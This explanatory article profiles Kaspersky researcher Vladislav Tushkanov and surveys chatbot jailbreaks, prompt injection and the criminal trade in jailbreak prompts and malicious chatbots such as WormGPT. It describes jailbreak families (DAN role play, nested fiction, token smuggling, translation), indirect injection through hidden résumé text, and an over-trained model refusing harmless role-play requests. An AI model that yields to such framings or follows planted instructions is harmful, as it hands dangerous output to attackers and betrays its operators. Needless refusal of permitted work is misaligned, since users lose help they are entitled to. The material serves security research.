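# Vladislav Tushkanov on chatbot jailbreaks and their dark-web market

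## Who Vladislav Tushkanov is and what a jailbreak is

Vladislav Tushkanov is a machine-learning researcher at Kaspersky, a cybersecurity company founded in 1997 that sells to consumers, businesses and governments. Since 2023 he has written and commented on the security of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks that generate the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT. He covers jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give answers that its training should make it refuse. He also covers the trade in jailbreaks, and in chatbots that supposedly don't need them, which Kaspersky has observed on criminal forums.

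### Tushkanov's work at Kaspersky

Kaspersky's short biography describes Tushkanov as a data scientist who applies natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, to the company's products and processes, and who is interested in human psychology. Kaspersky gave his title as Lead Data Scientist in 2023. The company's press release *Indirect prompt injection* (2024), issued in August 2024, lists him as Research Development Group Manager in its Machine Learning Technology Research Team. Kaspersky (2026) still used that title in January 2026, in a set of predictions for the year.

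The team builds models that detect phishing websites, which are fakes that criminals set up to steal passwords and similar information. In 2023, for example, it tested whether ChatGPT could do the same job with no special preparation. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, published the write-up as *Can ChatGPT detect phishing links?*, and *ChatGPT shows promise in detecting phishing sites*, an article in the trade publication Help Net Security, attributed its words to Tushkanov.

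The team sent thousands of links to GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, and asked whether each one led to a phishing site. After discarding broken answers and refusals, the team had verdicts on 2,322 phishing links and 2,943 safe ones. The model caught 87.2% of the phishing links but also wrongly flagged 23.2% of the safe ones. Earlier researchers had built a network for a very similar task that caught about 85% of phishing links with a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%.

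The team then asked instead whether each link was safe to visit, guessing that the milder wording would make the model less suspicious, but the false alarm rate rose to 64.3%. In another test, the team gave the model 200 links twice, in identical words, and nine of the verdicts changed.

Those last two results are a good place to start in understanding jailbreaks. A small change of wording greatly changed the model's behaviour, in the opposite direction from the one the specialists expected, and the same wording did not always get the same answer. People who write jailbreaks rely on small changes of wording having large effects, but they have to put up with inconsistent answers.

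Tushkanov concluded that ChatGPT might reason about phishing as well as an intern-level analyst, but that it tended to hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence. Some of its explanations cited domain registration records that it had no means of looking up. The figures are for a 2023 model and don't show what models can do in 2026. His conclusion is still more informative than much of what Kaspersky's press office has quoted from him, such as his description of AI as "a double-edged sword" in Kaspersky's *Cybersecurity in the AI era*.

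### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A language model's developer first trains it to predict the next token, a word or a piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. The resulting network can plausibly continue almost any text. At this stage it does not refuse anything, so it continues a question about explosives just as it would one about bread.

Safety training, the part that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, comes afterwards. Developers commonly do it in two steps:

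- People write out good replies to sample requests, including polite refusals of the harmful ones, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
- The model then produces several replies to the same request, and people rate them against each other. The developer trains a second network to predict these ratings and uses its scores to adjust the chatbot, so that the kind of reply people preferred becomes more probable and the kind they disliked becomes less so.

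Researchers call the second step reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Securelist's *Story of the year*, a December 2023 report, Tushkanov and three co-authors named it as one of the techniques developers use to build their own restrictions into a model. Their examples of what a chatbot may refuse to do are characterising people by their demographics, explaining how to prepare controlled substances, and swearing.

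The procedure changes which replies are likely but removes little of what the network learned about explosives. A refusal is therefore more a tendency than a barrier, and a jailbreak can draw out the knowledge that remains.

Kaspersky's *ChatGPT jailbreaks*, a blog article of 17 May 2023, gives two reasons why companies restrict what their chatbots say. The first is that some content is dangerous, such as instructions for making bombs or committing crimes, which the article connects with the "supposed existential threat" of AI. The second is commercial, since developers hope that other companies will build services on their models, and no company wants a foul-mouthed chatbot doing its technical support. Tushkanov and his co-authors made the same commercial point that December, using the example of a bot that produces racial slurs on a page carrying the company's branding.

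The commercial reason explains more of the refusals users ran into. A chatbot may decline to tell a dirty joke because it would embarrass the company, but fear of bomb-making cannot explain that refusal. "Getting past the safety rules" can therefore mean anything from a trivial act to a crime, and a count of jailbreaks that does not separate them is hard to interpret.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and malicious chatbots

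A chatbot on a shop's website works under two sets of rules. The model's developer put one set in through safety training. The shop, as the operator of the service, adds its own in a system prompt, which is text in ordinary language that the model receives before the conversation. *Story of the year* gives an example that tells the model to consider itself "KasperskyGPT", a cybersecurity expert whose answers are brief and correct. An operator's rules can concern anything, such as telling the bot to discuss only delivery dates or never to discuss a competitor.

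A jailbreak is an attempt to get around the rules a developer sets for a chatbot. Suppose a user asks for a dirty joke and the chatbot declines. The user then asks it to play a vulgar stand-up comedian in a story, and it tells the joke as dialogue. This is a role-play jailbreak, in which the user asks the model to speak as a character who is not bound by the model's rules. Role-play jailbreaks were among the earliest kinds to become popular.

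Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM-based system follow new instructions in place of its operator's. Securelist's *What is prompt injection?*, a study from August 2024, gives the example of an online store's support bot. Instead of asking about a delivery, a customer tells the bot to ignore its instructions and tell a joke. Safety training doesn't block a clean joke, but the bot has stopped doing the job the store gave it. In a better-known case, users persuaded a car dealership's chatbot to sell them a vehicle for $1, a sale the dealership declined to honour.

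This works because the system prompt, the customer's message and any web page the system fetches all reach the model as text. Kaspersky attributes the weakness to the model's inability to tell a developer's instructions from a user's input. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but according to the August 2024 study, many systems remained open to the simple ruse.

The instructions need not come from the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, February 2023) describes the indirect form of the attack, in which someone plants the instructions in a web page, email or file that the system will later read. For example, a job applicant might add a line to a résumé, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system that screens it to praise the candidate. A recruiter who asks the system for a summary may never find out. Unlike a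 jailbreak, which the user carries out, this attack tricks the user.

A malicious chatbot is a product that its seller advertises to criminals as free of safety rules. WormGPT and FraudGPT are the names that come up most. If the advertisement is true, a customer who asks for the dirty joke from the earlier example gets it at the first attempt, without needing the comedian. The seller might manage this by training a model that never learned to refuse. Or the seller might put a jailbreak between the customer and somebody else's model, in which case the customer is paying for a jailbreak sold under a brand name. Trend Micro, another security company, reported in *KI-Cybercrime* that criminals seemed to have given up on training their own models and were jailbreaking existing ones.

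Not everyone distinguishes between these terms. In 2026 Google described direct prompt injection as the case where a user "jailbreaks" a chatbot, which treats the first two terms as one. Tushkanov and his co-authors separated them in December 2023, but in their example of prompt injection, a user tells a chatbot to drop its instructions and become one that writes malware. That is also a jailbreak if the model's developer had trained it to refuse such work.

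One message can combine a jailbreak with other instructions, and this combination is the worrying case. Kaspersky's May 2023 article described a hypothetical example in which a chatbot reads an outside document containing a jailbreak and some instructions, then carries out the instructions regardless of the limits it learned in training. The harm depends on what the system can do. A chatbot that only writes text can embarrass its operator, while an agent, which is an LLM-based system that can use tools such as email or a command line, could follow instructions to send a message or run a command.

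### The documents and their authors

Kaspersky published most of the sources for Tushkanov's views, and his role in them varies.

- *ChatGPT jailbreaks*, 17 May 2023. This is a survey of the techniques then in circulation, with some experiments of the company's own. Tushkanov's authorship of it is unconfirmed, so its claims count as Kaspersky's.
- *Story of the year*, December 2023. The French edition, *Récit de l'année*, by Tushkanov, Sergeev and colleagues, gives the full list of authors: Vladislav Tushkanov, Victor Sergeev, Andrey Ochepovsky and Yuliya Shlychkova. On jailbreaks and prompt injection it is the most substantial text that certainly has his name on it, though he shares it with three other people.
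- The dark-web study, January 2024. Tushkanov's colleague Alisa Kulishenko presented this one. It draws on almost 3,000 posts from 2023, a figure that InfoKomputer, an Indonesian technology outlet, reported along with the name of the Kaspersky service that found them, Digital Footprint Intelligence. The counts are not Tushkanov's work.
- The study of indirect prompt injection, August 2024. Its author mentions receiving job offers that were plainly an LLM's rewording of his own online profile, so one man seems to have written it. Kaspersky's press release of 13 August quotes Tushkanov on the findings but credits the research to "Kaspersky researchers". The quotation is safely his, and the findings are the company's.

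The term "dark web" ordinarily means sites that people can reach only with special software such as the Tor browser. Kaspersky uses it for criminal forums and marketplaces, and also for illicit channels on Telegram, a messaging app that anybody can install. Some of what the company reports as dark-web activity may therefore have been much easier to post and find than the name suggests.

Kaspersky also has a commercial interest in the subject. Digital Footprint Intelligence monitors the dark web for paying clients, so the company stands to gain if criminals look busy there. That is a reason to look closely at what the analysts counted as a post about AI crime and how much of the talk led to anything, though not a reason to suppose that anyone made the numbers up. Tushkanov and his co-authors wrote in December 2023 that they doubted generative AI would change the threat landscape much any time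 soon, which is not what the sales interest would predict.

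## How jailbreaks worked and why safety training gave way

When Kaspersky surveyed jailbreaks in May 2023, they had existed for about six months. Most of those in circulation were fictional scenarios in which users gave the model a role, a setting or a job that made the forbidden reply seem like the right one.

### The families in circulation in 2023

The most famous jailbreak was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a role-play prompt in which users asked ChatGPT to speak as an alter ego with none of its restrictions. As DAN, the chatbot swore and gave outspoken political opinions. The prompt exploited the model's readiness to follow detailed instructions about how to speak, which developers had deliberately trained into it.

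Other users had the chatbot play existing fictional characters. They asked the drill sergeant from *Full Metal Jacket* about firearms and Walter White, the teacher who makes drugs in *Breaking Bad*, about chemistry. Using a famous character saves the user some work, because the model's training data includes a lot about how Walter White talks and what he knows, and a faithful imitation is already likely to touch on the forbidden subject.

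Some users added threats, telling the model that it had a stock of points, would lose some whenever it dropped the DAN persona, and would be shut down at zero. The points were fictional. If the threat helped, it was probably because the model was continuing a story, and threatened characters in stories usually give in. Kaspersky reported only that the technique was said to help. In one case, DAN made the same threat to a user who was pretending to be an ethical chatbot.

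Another family of jailbreaks presented the conversation as a developers' test of how toxic the model could be. An offensive answer would be legitimate in a real test, and these jailbreaks exploited the model's inability to check who was writing to it.

According to Kaspersky, role-play jailbreaks stopped working some time after ChatGPT's release, and users responded by nesting one story inside another. A prompt might ask the model to simulate a system that was writing a story about a programmer. Each layer made the request less like the plain ones developers had trained the model to refuse, and the innermost story was nominally fiction.

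The last two families of jailbreaks relied on particular skills of language models. Because models handle code well, some users described an imaginary program, itself a language model, and asked what it would print, which made the request look like a computation. The same format helped users split a forbidden instruction into harmless-looking fragments, a trick known as token smuggling. Others presented the job as translation, so that the model wrote the dangerous text in another language and then translated it into English. This worked only sometimes, and it relied on models being able to write in more languages than they reliably refuse in.

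### Kaspersky's own tests

Kaspersky also tried two scenarios of its own. The first came from the second Harry Potter book, in which an enchanted diary holds the memory of the young villain Voldemort. The diary is much like a chatbot because it replies to whatever its owner writes and knows nothing later than Voldemort's schooldays. Kaspersky had models play the young Voldemort and placed a dangerous request inside his plot.

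The scenario worked on three systems, and Kaspersky called it very reliable. One of them produced the dialogue and then deleted it, which suggests that a separate filter checked the text after the model wrote it. The result seems to conflict with the statement that role-play jailbreaks had stopped working. Presumably developers had blocked the well-known prompts, but the method still worked with a new character.

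The second scenario had a model imagine a future in which chatbots talk to each other in their own language, and then answer a dangerous question in that language. This worked far less often, though the answers were detailed when it did. It also needed token smuggling, and it succeeded less often as the request grew more dangerous.

Four changes to the form of the text got nowhere, though not all for the same reason:

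- Kaspersky asked for replies in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. The model couldn't do the shifting, and the conversation broke down.
- It asked for words spelled backwards. The model agreed, but what it wrote was mostly meaningless.
- It wrote to the model in leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits. The model understood and refused as usual.
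- It asked for replies made only of consonants, and reported nothing of interest.

Only the leetspeak result is clear evidence that safety training worked. The cipher and the backwards spelling failed because the model wasn't capable enough, so they might succeed on the next model.

These are anecdotes more than measurements. Kaspersky didn't name the three systems or give success rates or the number of trials, so "very reliable" could mean three successes out of three or fifty out of fifty. It also didn't report whether the same systems refused the same requests when asked plainly, so it is hard to know how much the fiction contributed.

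### Why jailbreaks were easy to write and hard to keep

Kaspersky pointed out that many people could attack a chatbot because users control it in ordinary language. Writing a jailbreak takes patience and some imagination but no programming.

Keeping a jailbreak working is harder, partly because of chance. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a refusal has a 90% probability, about one attempt in ten gets a different response. Kaspersky noted that some jailbreaks worked reliably, while others worked only occasionally or only for certain requests. Newer models' responses still vary. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from SecureBio, a group that tests models on biological risks, describes the same model responding differently to the same prompts on different days.

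Another difficulty is that companies store conversations, study the successful attacks and train against them, so most jailbreaks eventually stop working. Users then change the story and try again. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave "democratized red teaming", or letting the public attack a system so that its maker can find the flaws, as one reason for releasing the models. A jailbreak bought on the criminal market is also of limited use, since the prompt may stop working within weeks.

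But a jailbreak gets patched only if someone acts on it. Ben-Gurion University's *Proceed with Caution* describes how Michael Fire and Lior Rokach built a jailbreak that worked on several leading models and reported it to the companies. One never replied, and others dismissed it as non-critical. In May 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model (*Security Stress Test*, 2026).

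### Two explanations

Patching explains why a given prompt stops working, but not why there is always another that works. The most influential answer came two months after Kaspersky's article, in *Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) of the University of California, Berkeley. They proposed two ways in which safety training fails.

They called the first "competing objectives." Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them conflict.

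In the earlier example, a user gets a dirty joke by asking for a story about a vulgar comedian. The model has learned not to refuse harmless instructions, and writing a story is harmless, so it starts writing. Once the comedian has greeted the audience, a polite refusal would be a bizarre next line, because hardly any text in the model's training data continues that way. The model's training to follow instructions and produce plausible text now outweighs its training to refuse, so it writes the joke.

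The second failure is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a huge range of text, but its safety training uses far fewer and more ordinary examples. Suppose the user leaves out the comedian and asks for the same joke in Morse code. The model may have learned Morse from the internet, but the people who wrote its sample refusals probably wrote none in Morse. So it can understand the request without having learned to refuse it in that form. Unlike the first failure, this one doesn't involve competing aims.

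DAN mostly belongs under the first heading. Wei and colleagues attributed its success to its dense instructions for playing the character and to the reply format it required. Translation and token smuggling belong under the second heading.

To test the idea, they tried 30 methods, including asking directly, on 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of their own models. They labelled the answers by hand. The percentages are the share of requests that got an on-topic answer.

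| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking plainly | 3% | 0% |
| Most effective role-play prompt from a sharing site | 75% | 0% |
| Most effective combination of simple tricks | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks works | 100% | 100% |

The first row gives the comparison that Kaspersky's tests lacked. Wei and colleagues also built controls into the attacks. One attack restricted the wording of the reply to rule out the usual refusal phrases, and it worked on 25% of the requests with GPT-4. When the researchers reversed those restrictions and changed nothing else, it worked on none. This is decent evidence that the attack succeeded because its instructions conflicted with the model's safety training, and not just because the prompt was odd.

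The Claude column shows the limits of patching. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 specifically against harmful role play, so thoroughly that the model refused even a harmless request when it came inside a role-play prompt. This made the model less useful to ordinary users, and attackers could still jailbreak it with other methods.

*Jailbroken* also bears on Kaspersky's failed cipher. When Wei and colleagues used a Caesar cipher, 62% of GPT-4's answers and 91% of Claude's were too confused or off-topic to count as a success or a failure. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not follow requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 could, which made it vulnerable, and it answered 34% of the harmful requests when the attack also asked for encoded replies. Role play, by contrast, worked better on the smaller model.

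Wei and colleagues therefore argued that bigger models would not solve the problem. More data and computing power give a model new abilities, and safety training has to cover each one. Scale also doesn't remove the competition between objectives. The human-feedback training behind GPT-4, as they described it, also penalises the model for moving too far from the original text predictor, so the training objective itself includes some trade-off between refusing and continuing the text plausibly. They proposed making safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they guard, because a simple filter can miss messages it is unable to decode.

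Wei and colleagues called their two failures hypotheses, and could confirm them only indirectly because they had no access to the inside of GPT-4 or Claude. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the specific reasons for these failures insufficiently understood, and treated the pair as a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for the second one from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist separately. The two failures also overlap in practice, since a story within a story gives the model instructions to follow and is also unlike anything in its safety training. The hypotheses are still more useful than a list of tricks because they predict where new tricks will appear.

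A prediction of that sort came true with poetry. Kaspersky's *Jailbreaking in verse* (2026) describes a study in which researchers had an AI model rewrite known harmful prompts as verse, changing only the style, and sent both versions to 25 models. With verse, the share of unsafe answers rose by nearly 68 percentage points for one DeepSeek model but fell slightly for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Verse is about as far from a typical safety-training example as Morse code is, but the difference between the two models suggests that developers can narrow the gap.

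### Resistance in 2025 and 2026

Most of the old tricks no longer work, but the idea behind them still can. According to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a bulletin from the US Congress's audit agency, developers had blocked DAN by December 2025, but role play could still succeed, particularly when combined with other techniques. Earlier that year, the CERT Coordination Center had warned in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) that fictional framing still worked on chatbots from several major vendors. Some of those vendors then changed their services.

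Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would leave nothing for a jailbreak to draw out, but Kaspersky's 2026 article was pessimistic about doing this. Cleaning the training data is a huge job, and a finished model's knowledge is spread across billions of parameters, so erasing one subject tends to damage others. The UK government's AI Security Institute was a little more hopeful in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, citing early evidence that leaving certain harmful sources out of training can work without harming useful abilities, though how precisely this can be done remains unclear.

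The bigger change since 2023 is that some developers now add classifiers, separate models that read the conversation and block what looks dangerous, instead of relying on the chatbot to refuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such system. The company started with a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which permitted mustard recipes, for example, but not mustard gas. Claude used the list to generate many sample requests and answers. Anthropic then translated samples into other languages and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, to try to close the gap that Wei and colleagues had described.

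Anthropic tested the classifier system with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective attacks then known. The share that drew harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers required 23.7% more computing and slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

It then invited the public to try. Over a week in February 2025, 339 people who got past at least one of eight questions about chemical weapons spent roughly 3,700 hours on the system. Four of them got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works across many requests. Role play was among the methods that succeeded.

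Later testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request in pieces for the model to reassemble, a larger-scale version of Kaspersky's token smuggling, or have the model disguise its answer in innocent words. The second version of the system therefore checks question and answer together. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) presented it in *Constitutional Classifiers++* in January 2026. A first check that takes little computing examines the model's internal activity in every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours turned up one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The system refused 0.05% of harmless queries and needed about 1% more computing.

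Those are a company's figures for its own product, but outside testers have found a similar trend. The AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. They have found ways around the safeguards of every system they have tested, and some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic tricks that anyone could find. Protection was also much better for biology than for most other subjects. Across models, general ability had almost no correlation with resistance to attack, which fits the Berkeley argument that scale would not fix the problem. The institute attributed the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort companies had put into safeguards.

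FAR.AI found the same unevenness in the cost of jailbreaking different models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it ran identical attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that finding such a jailbreak for them would cost more than $14,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for under $300, and Grok 4.5 for $58 across every field or $24 for cyberattacks alone. All the weaknesses were of known types, and other developers had already deployed defences against them.

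The newest models still give way occasionally. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are low, but they are per attempt. If attempts were independent, which they aren't quite, about 24 would give an even chance of breaking a model that fails 2.9% of the time. A real attacker would also risk the developer noticing the failed attempts.

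Safety training on its own is still not dependable. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of that model that rarely refused requests in one test about evading screening when its biological classifiers were switched off. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Every variant with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the outer safeguards were compensating for a failure in the early variant's safety training. Full safeguards also fail. Dille's *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (November 2026) reported that those on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had not stopped federal investigators from developing detailed attack plans.

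Such layers protect only a model that runs on its developer's computers. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download a copy, disable the classifiers and cheaply train away the refusals. The developer can't patch that copy, and whoever runs it doesn't need a jailbreak.

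## What was for sale on the dark web

Most of the sellers whom researchers studied in 2023 sold prompts for getting around the rules of other companies' models, or access to those models. Few ran downloaded models of their own. Kaspersky's Digital Footprint Intelligence service tried to gauge this trade by counting posts on criminal forums and Telegram channels.

### Kaspersky's counts for 2023

Kaspersky found nearly 3,000 dark-web posts from 2023 about illegal uses of ChatGPT and other AI tools, according to its press release of 24 January 2024, *Cybercrime AI experimentation in the dark web*. The number of posts peaked in March, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Roughly another 3,000 posts offered ChatGPT accounts.

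Kaspersky's analysts found 249 offers of sets of jailbreak prompts during the year, according to a summary of their full report in Cyber Security News' *3000+ Discussions on Dark Web Posts to Use ChatGPT for Illegal Purposes*. The figure isn't in the press release. Kaspersky's *Get more insights from our experts* lists the full report under the title *Shadowy innovation*.

In the first 3,000 posts, some forum members discussed using ChatGPT to sort stolen data. One member who was recruiting a team for fraud with stolen payment cards mentioned using AI to write code. Another proposed malware that would use OpenAI's service to keep changing its own code, though Kaspersky had not seen any such malware in use.

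Kaspersky's descriptions of what it counted also differ. One version of the press release includes posts "talking about tools that rely on AI technologies", while the version for American readers (Kaspersky, 2024) mentions only illegal uses. Under the broader description, a post that only remarked on a new chatbot could count.

If the 249 offers are among the 3,000 posts, they make up about 8% of them, but neither the press release nor the coverage of the full report makes clear how the two figures relate. Claremont Graduate University's *The AI Data Broker Economy* (2025) describes the category as offers "to distribute and sell" prompt sets, so some of the sets may have been free. Cyber Security News noted that not everyone who offered them had criminal intent. The number of offers also doesn't show how many sales took place, since one advertisement can have many buyers or none.

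Kaspersky didn't say how many posts there were on all subjects, so its figures don't show whether 3,000 was a lot. *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, a November 2023 study of four criminal forums by the security company Sophos, found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of the forums, against almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period.

Alisa Kulishenko, the Kaspersky analyst who presented the counts, concluded that language models were lowering the barrier to entry into cybercrime and might in some cases increase the number of attacks. But she thought they were unlikely to revolutionise attacks, "at least in 2024", partly because defenders automate too.

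Her point about the barrier to entry is mainly about beginners, and the beginners Sophos observed were making little progress. They wanted chatbots to write malware for them, but often couldn't get past the refusals or, when they did, couldn't understand the errors in the code.

Tushkanov and three colleagues had written about this market in a December 2023 report for Securelist, a month before the counts came out. They described the same kinds of forum talk, including the exchange of jailbreaks, and named WormGPT as an example of a criminal counterpart to ordinary chatbots. In their experience, most of the hacking advice that LLMs gave could be found more efficiently with a search engine. Tushkanov doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the 249 offers or the trade in accounts.

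### Prompt sets and accounts

A prompt set is a collection of texts that the buyer pastes into a chatbot. The natural customer is someone who wants forbidden answers but lacks the patience to work out a jailbreak. Prompt sets were poor value because similar jailbreaks were free. Sophos pointed out that people shared them on social media, YouTube and dedicated websites, and it saw little evidence that criminals were inventing better ones. One member of Hackforums, an English-language forum popular with novices, warned the others against paying for basic jailbreaks.

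Sellers also offered OpenAI accounts. Some took them from the logs of password-stealing malware or broke into paid accounts, and advised buyers not to change any details so that the owner wouldn't notice. Others registered new accounts automatically and sold them in bundles, so buyers could switch to another as soon as OpenAI banned one.

A bundle makes most sense for somebody who expects to be banned, such as a criminal who plans to send jailbreaks all day. Sophos was less sure who wanted the stolen accounts, but suggested that a buyer might search the owner's old conversations for sensitive information, try the password on other sites, or just use the chatbot.

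The 3,000 posts offering accounts are weak evidence of interest in AI crime itself, because thieves sell whatever accounts they can get and ChatGPT was a popular new service. The number of accounts is also unknown. Kaspersky noted that sellers had repeated certain posts across several channels, which inflates the post count, but a single post could also offer a bundle of accounts.

### WormGPT and its imitators

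Sellers of malicious chatbots promised that customers wouldn't have to jailbreak anything or risk being banned. WormGPT was the most famous of these chatbots. Sophos dates its release to June 2023, when its developers began selling it on several criminal forums with posters and sample conversations. They claimed to have built it on GPT-J 6B, a small model that anyone could download.

More than 100 news sites covered WormGPT, according to Abnormal AI's *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?*, and the attention seems to have alarmed its developers. The chatbot's appeal had been its lack of rules, but in early August they blocked some subjects, including payment-card fraud and business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier to obtain a payment. The next day they shut it down and blamed the press.

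In the closing announcement, a developer wrote that "WormGPT is nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get equal or better results with a well-known jailbreak. The developer had an obvious reason to play the product down by then, but the tests described below suggest that the description was fair for the whole product category.

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, traced 84 payments, worth $28,325 in total, to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses. That would buy somewhat over 200 monthly subscriptions at the advertised price of €109. The first payment arrived on 20 July and the last on 12 September, about a month after WormGPT closed.

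Lin's team paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and a service called BLACKHATGPT but never received access to any of them. Forum users complained that WormGPT had been a scam all along, although Abnormal AI found testimonials from others who praised it. WormGPT may have been a real service whose website kept taking money after the service had stopped.

Other swindlers then used the WormGPT name. A Kaspersky press release carried by Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site, describes a number of websites that claimed to sell WormGPT, with different designs and prices. The original seller had asked for cryptocurrency, but some of these sites took credit cards and bank transfers. Some advertised a trial version but gave access only after payment. WormGPT's developers warned people about the fakes.

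Kulishenko said that the evidence against the sites was indirect and that certainty was impossible on the dark web. She took the sites as a sign of how popular malicious chatbots had become among criminals. The sites do show that the WormGPT name could attract buyers, but those buyers need only have read about the real tool, which the press had covered widely by then.

WormGPT's competitors got mixed reviews. XXXGPT appeared in July 2023 on XSS, a Russian-language forum, at $90 a month. One member asked whether it was anything more than a jailbreak, and another found that the demo still refused requests. FraudGPT's seller advertised that it could write malware that antivirus software couldn't detect, but forum members doubted both the claim and the seller. Evil-GPT, which cost $10, got kinder reviews, mostly as a cheap toy.

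### How well the products worked

Lin and colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington ran the fullest independent test of these services, which they call "Malla", short for malicious LLM applications. They presented the study at USENIX Security, a peer-reviewed conference. Using search terms related to language models, they collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums. After filtering the listings with GPT-4 and checking them by hand, they had 25 advertisements for 14 malicious chatbots. Post counts can therefore overstate the market, because very little of what a keyword search finds is a product of this kind.

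The team obtained nine of the 14 and asked them for malware, phishing emails and phishing websites, using requests taken from the sellers' advertisements. The table gives results for six of the nine. The percentages are shares of all answers to the relevant requests, and "readable" means the email scored as easy enough for a wide audience on a standard index.

| Service | Advertised price | Model behind it | Code that compiled | Readable phishing emails |
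|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 65% | 87% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 67% | 50% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% |

Lin and colleagues found no clear relation between price and quality. XXXGPT, one of the names Kaspersky singled out in its press release, was close to useless.

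All six services ran on OpenAI's models, as the third column shows. The Davinci models were older ones that Lin and colleagues classed as uncensored, so Evil-GPT's customers were paying for a model that OpenAI sold to developers. When OpenAI retired those models in January 2024, DarkGPT, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT stopped working. Only four of the nine services were still usable in March 2024.

The team asked all nine services for programs to exploit two published flaws in VICIdial, a call-centre system, and tested the results on a copy of the system. Of the 50 programs, 22 compiled, but none exploited either flaw. Eight of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw, and another eight only fetched the web page about it.

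The services did better at cruder work. Seven of their programs succeeded against WebGoat, a training system that is deliberately easy to attack. Two security professionals examined 30 samples of code that had compiled and passed a set of antivirus scanners, and judged 26 of them malicious, with functions such as deleting files or stealing browser cookies.

In a study by Lin and colleagues, people recognised the malicious chatbots' phishing more often than phishing made by humans, although language models were expected to be good at it. The study showed 83 American adults a mixture of genuine emails, older phishing emails written by people, and emails from the chatbots. The participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of the human-written ones. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%.

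This doesn't quite show that the chatbots wrote badly, because the crucial difference may have been the choice of ploy. Most of their emails urgently demanded account details or money, which people have learned to distrust, while the human-written ones more often invited the reader to reply or open a document. The researchers also removed sender addresses and links, which often give a phishing email away. All the tests used models from 2023 or earlier, so they can't show what a criminal could get from a jailbroken model now.

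Many criminals had reached a similar conclusion. Sophos found forum members who called ChatGPT overrated and unsuitable for writing malware, and others who worried that antivirus software would detect AI-written code more easily. None of the AI-generated malware it saw on Breach Forums or Hackforums looked novel or sophisticated. Some members did find AI helpful for dull programming jobs, such as translating code between languages.

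The administrator of XSS set up a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 to answer members' technical questions. It refused to tell one member how to write malware.

### The market by 2026

New names kept appearing after 2023, but the product stayed much the same. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a survey for Trend Micro at the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho concluded that the market had settled around a few lasting sellers, most of whom sold "jailbreak-as-a-service", or access to commercial models that the sellers had jailbroken. They found no model that criminals had built themselves and were running on their own machines.

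The main example is Xanthorox, which cost $300 a month. Its seller insisted it was an uncensored model running on private hardware. After examining it closely, Trend Micro's researchers concluded that it was almost certainly passing requests to mainstream models, including one of Google's, through a disguised route. KawaiiGPT did something similar with DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2, and its makers gave it away on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

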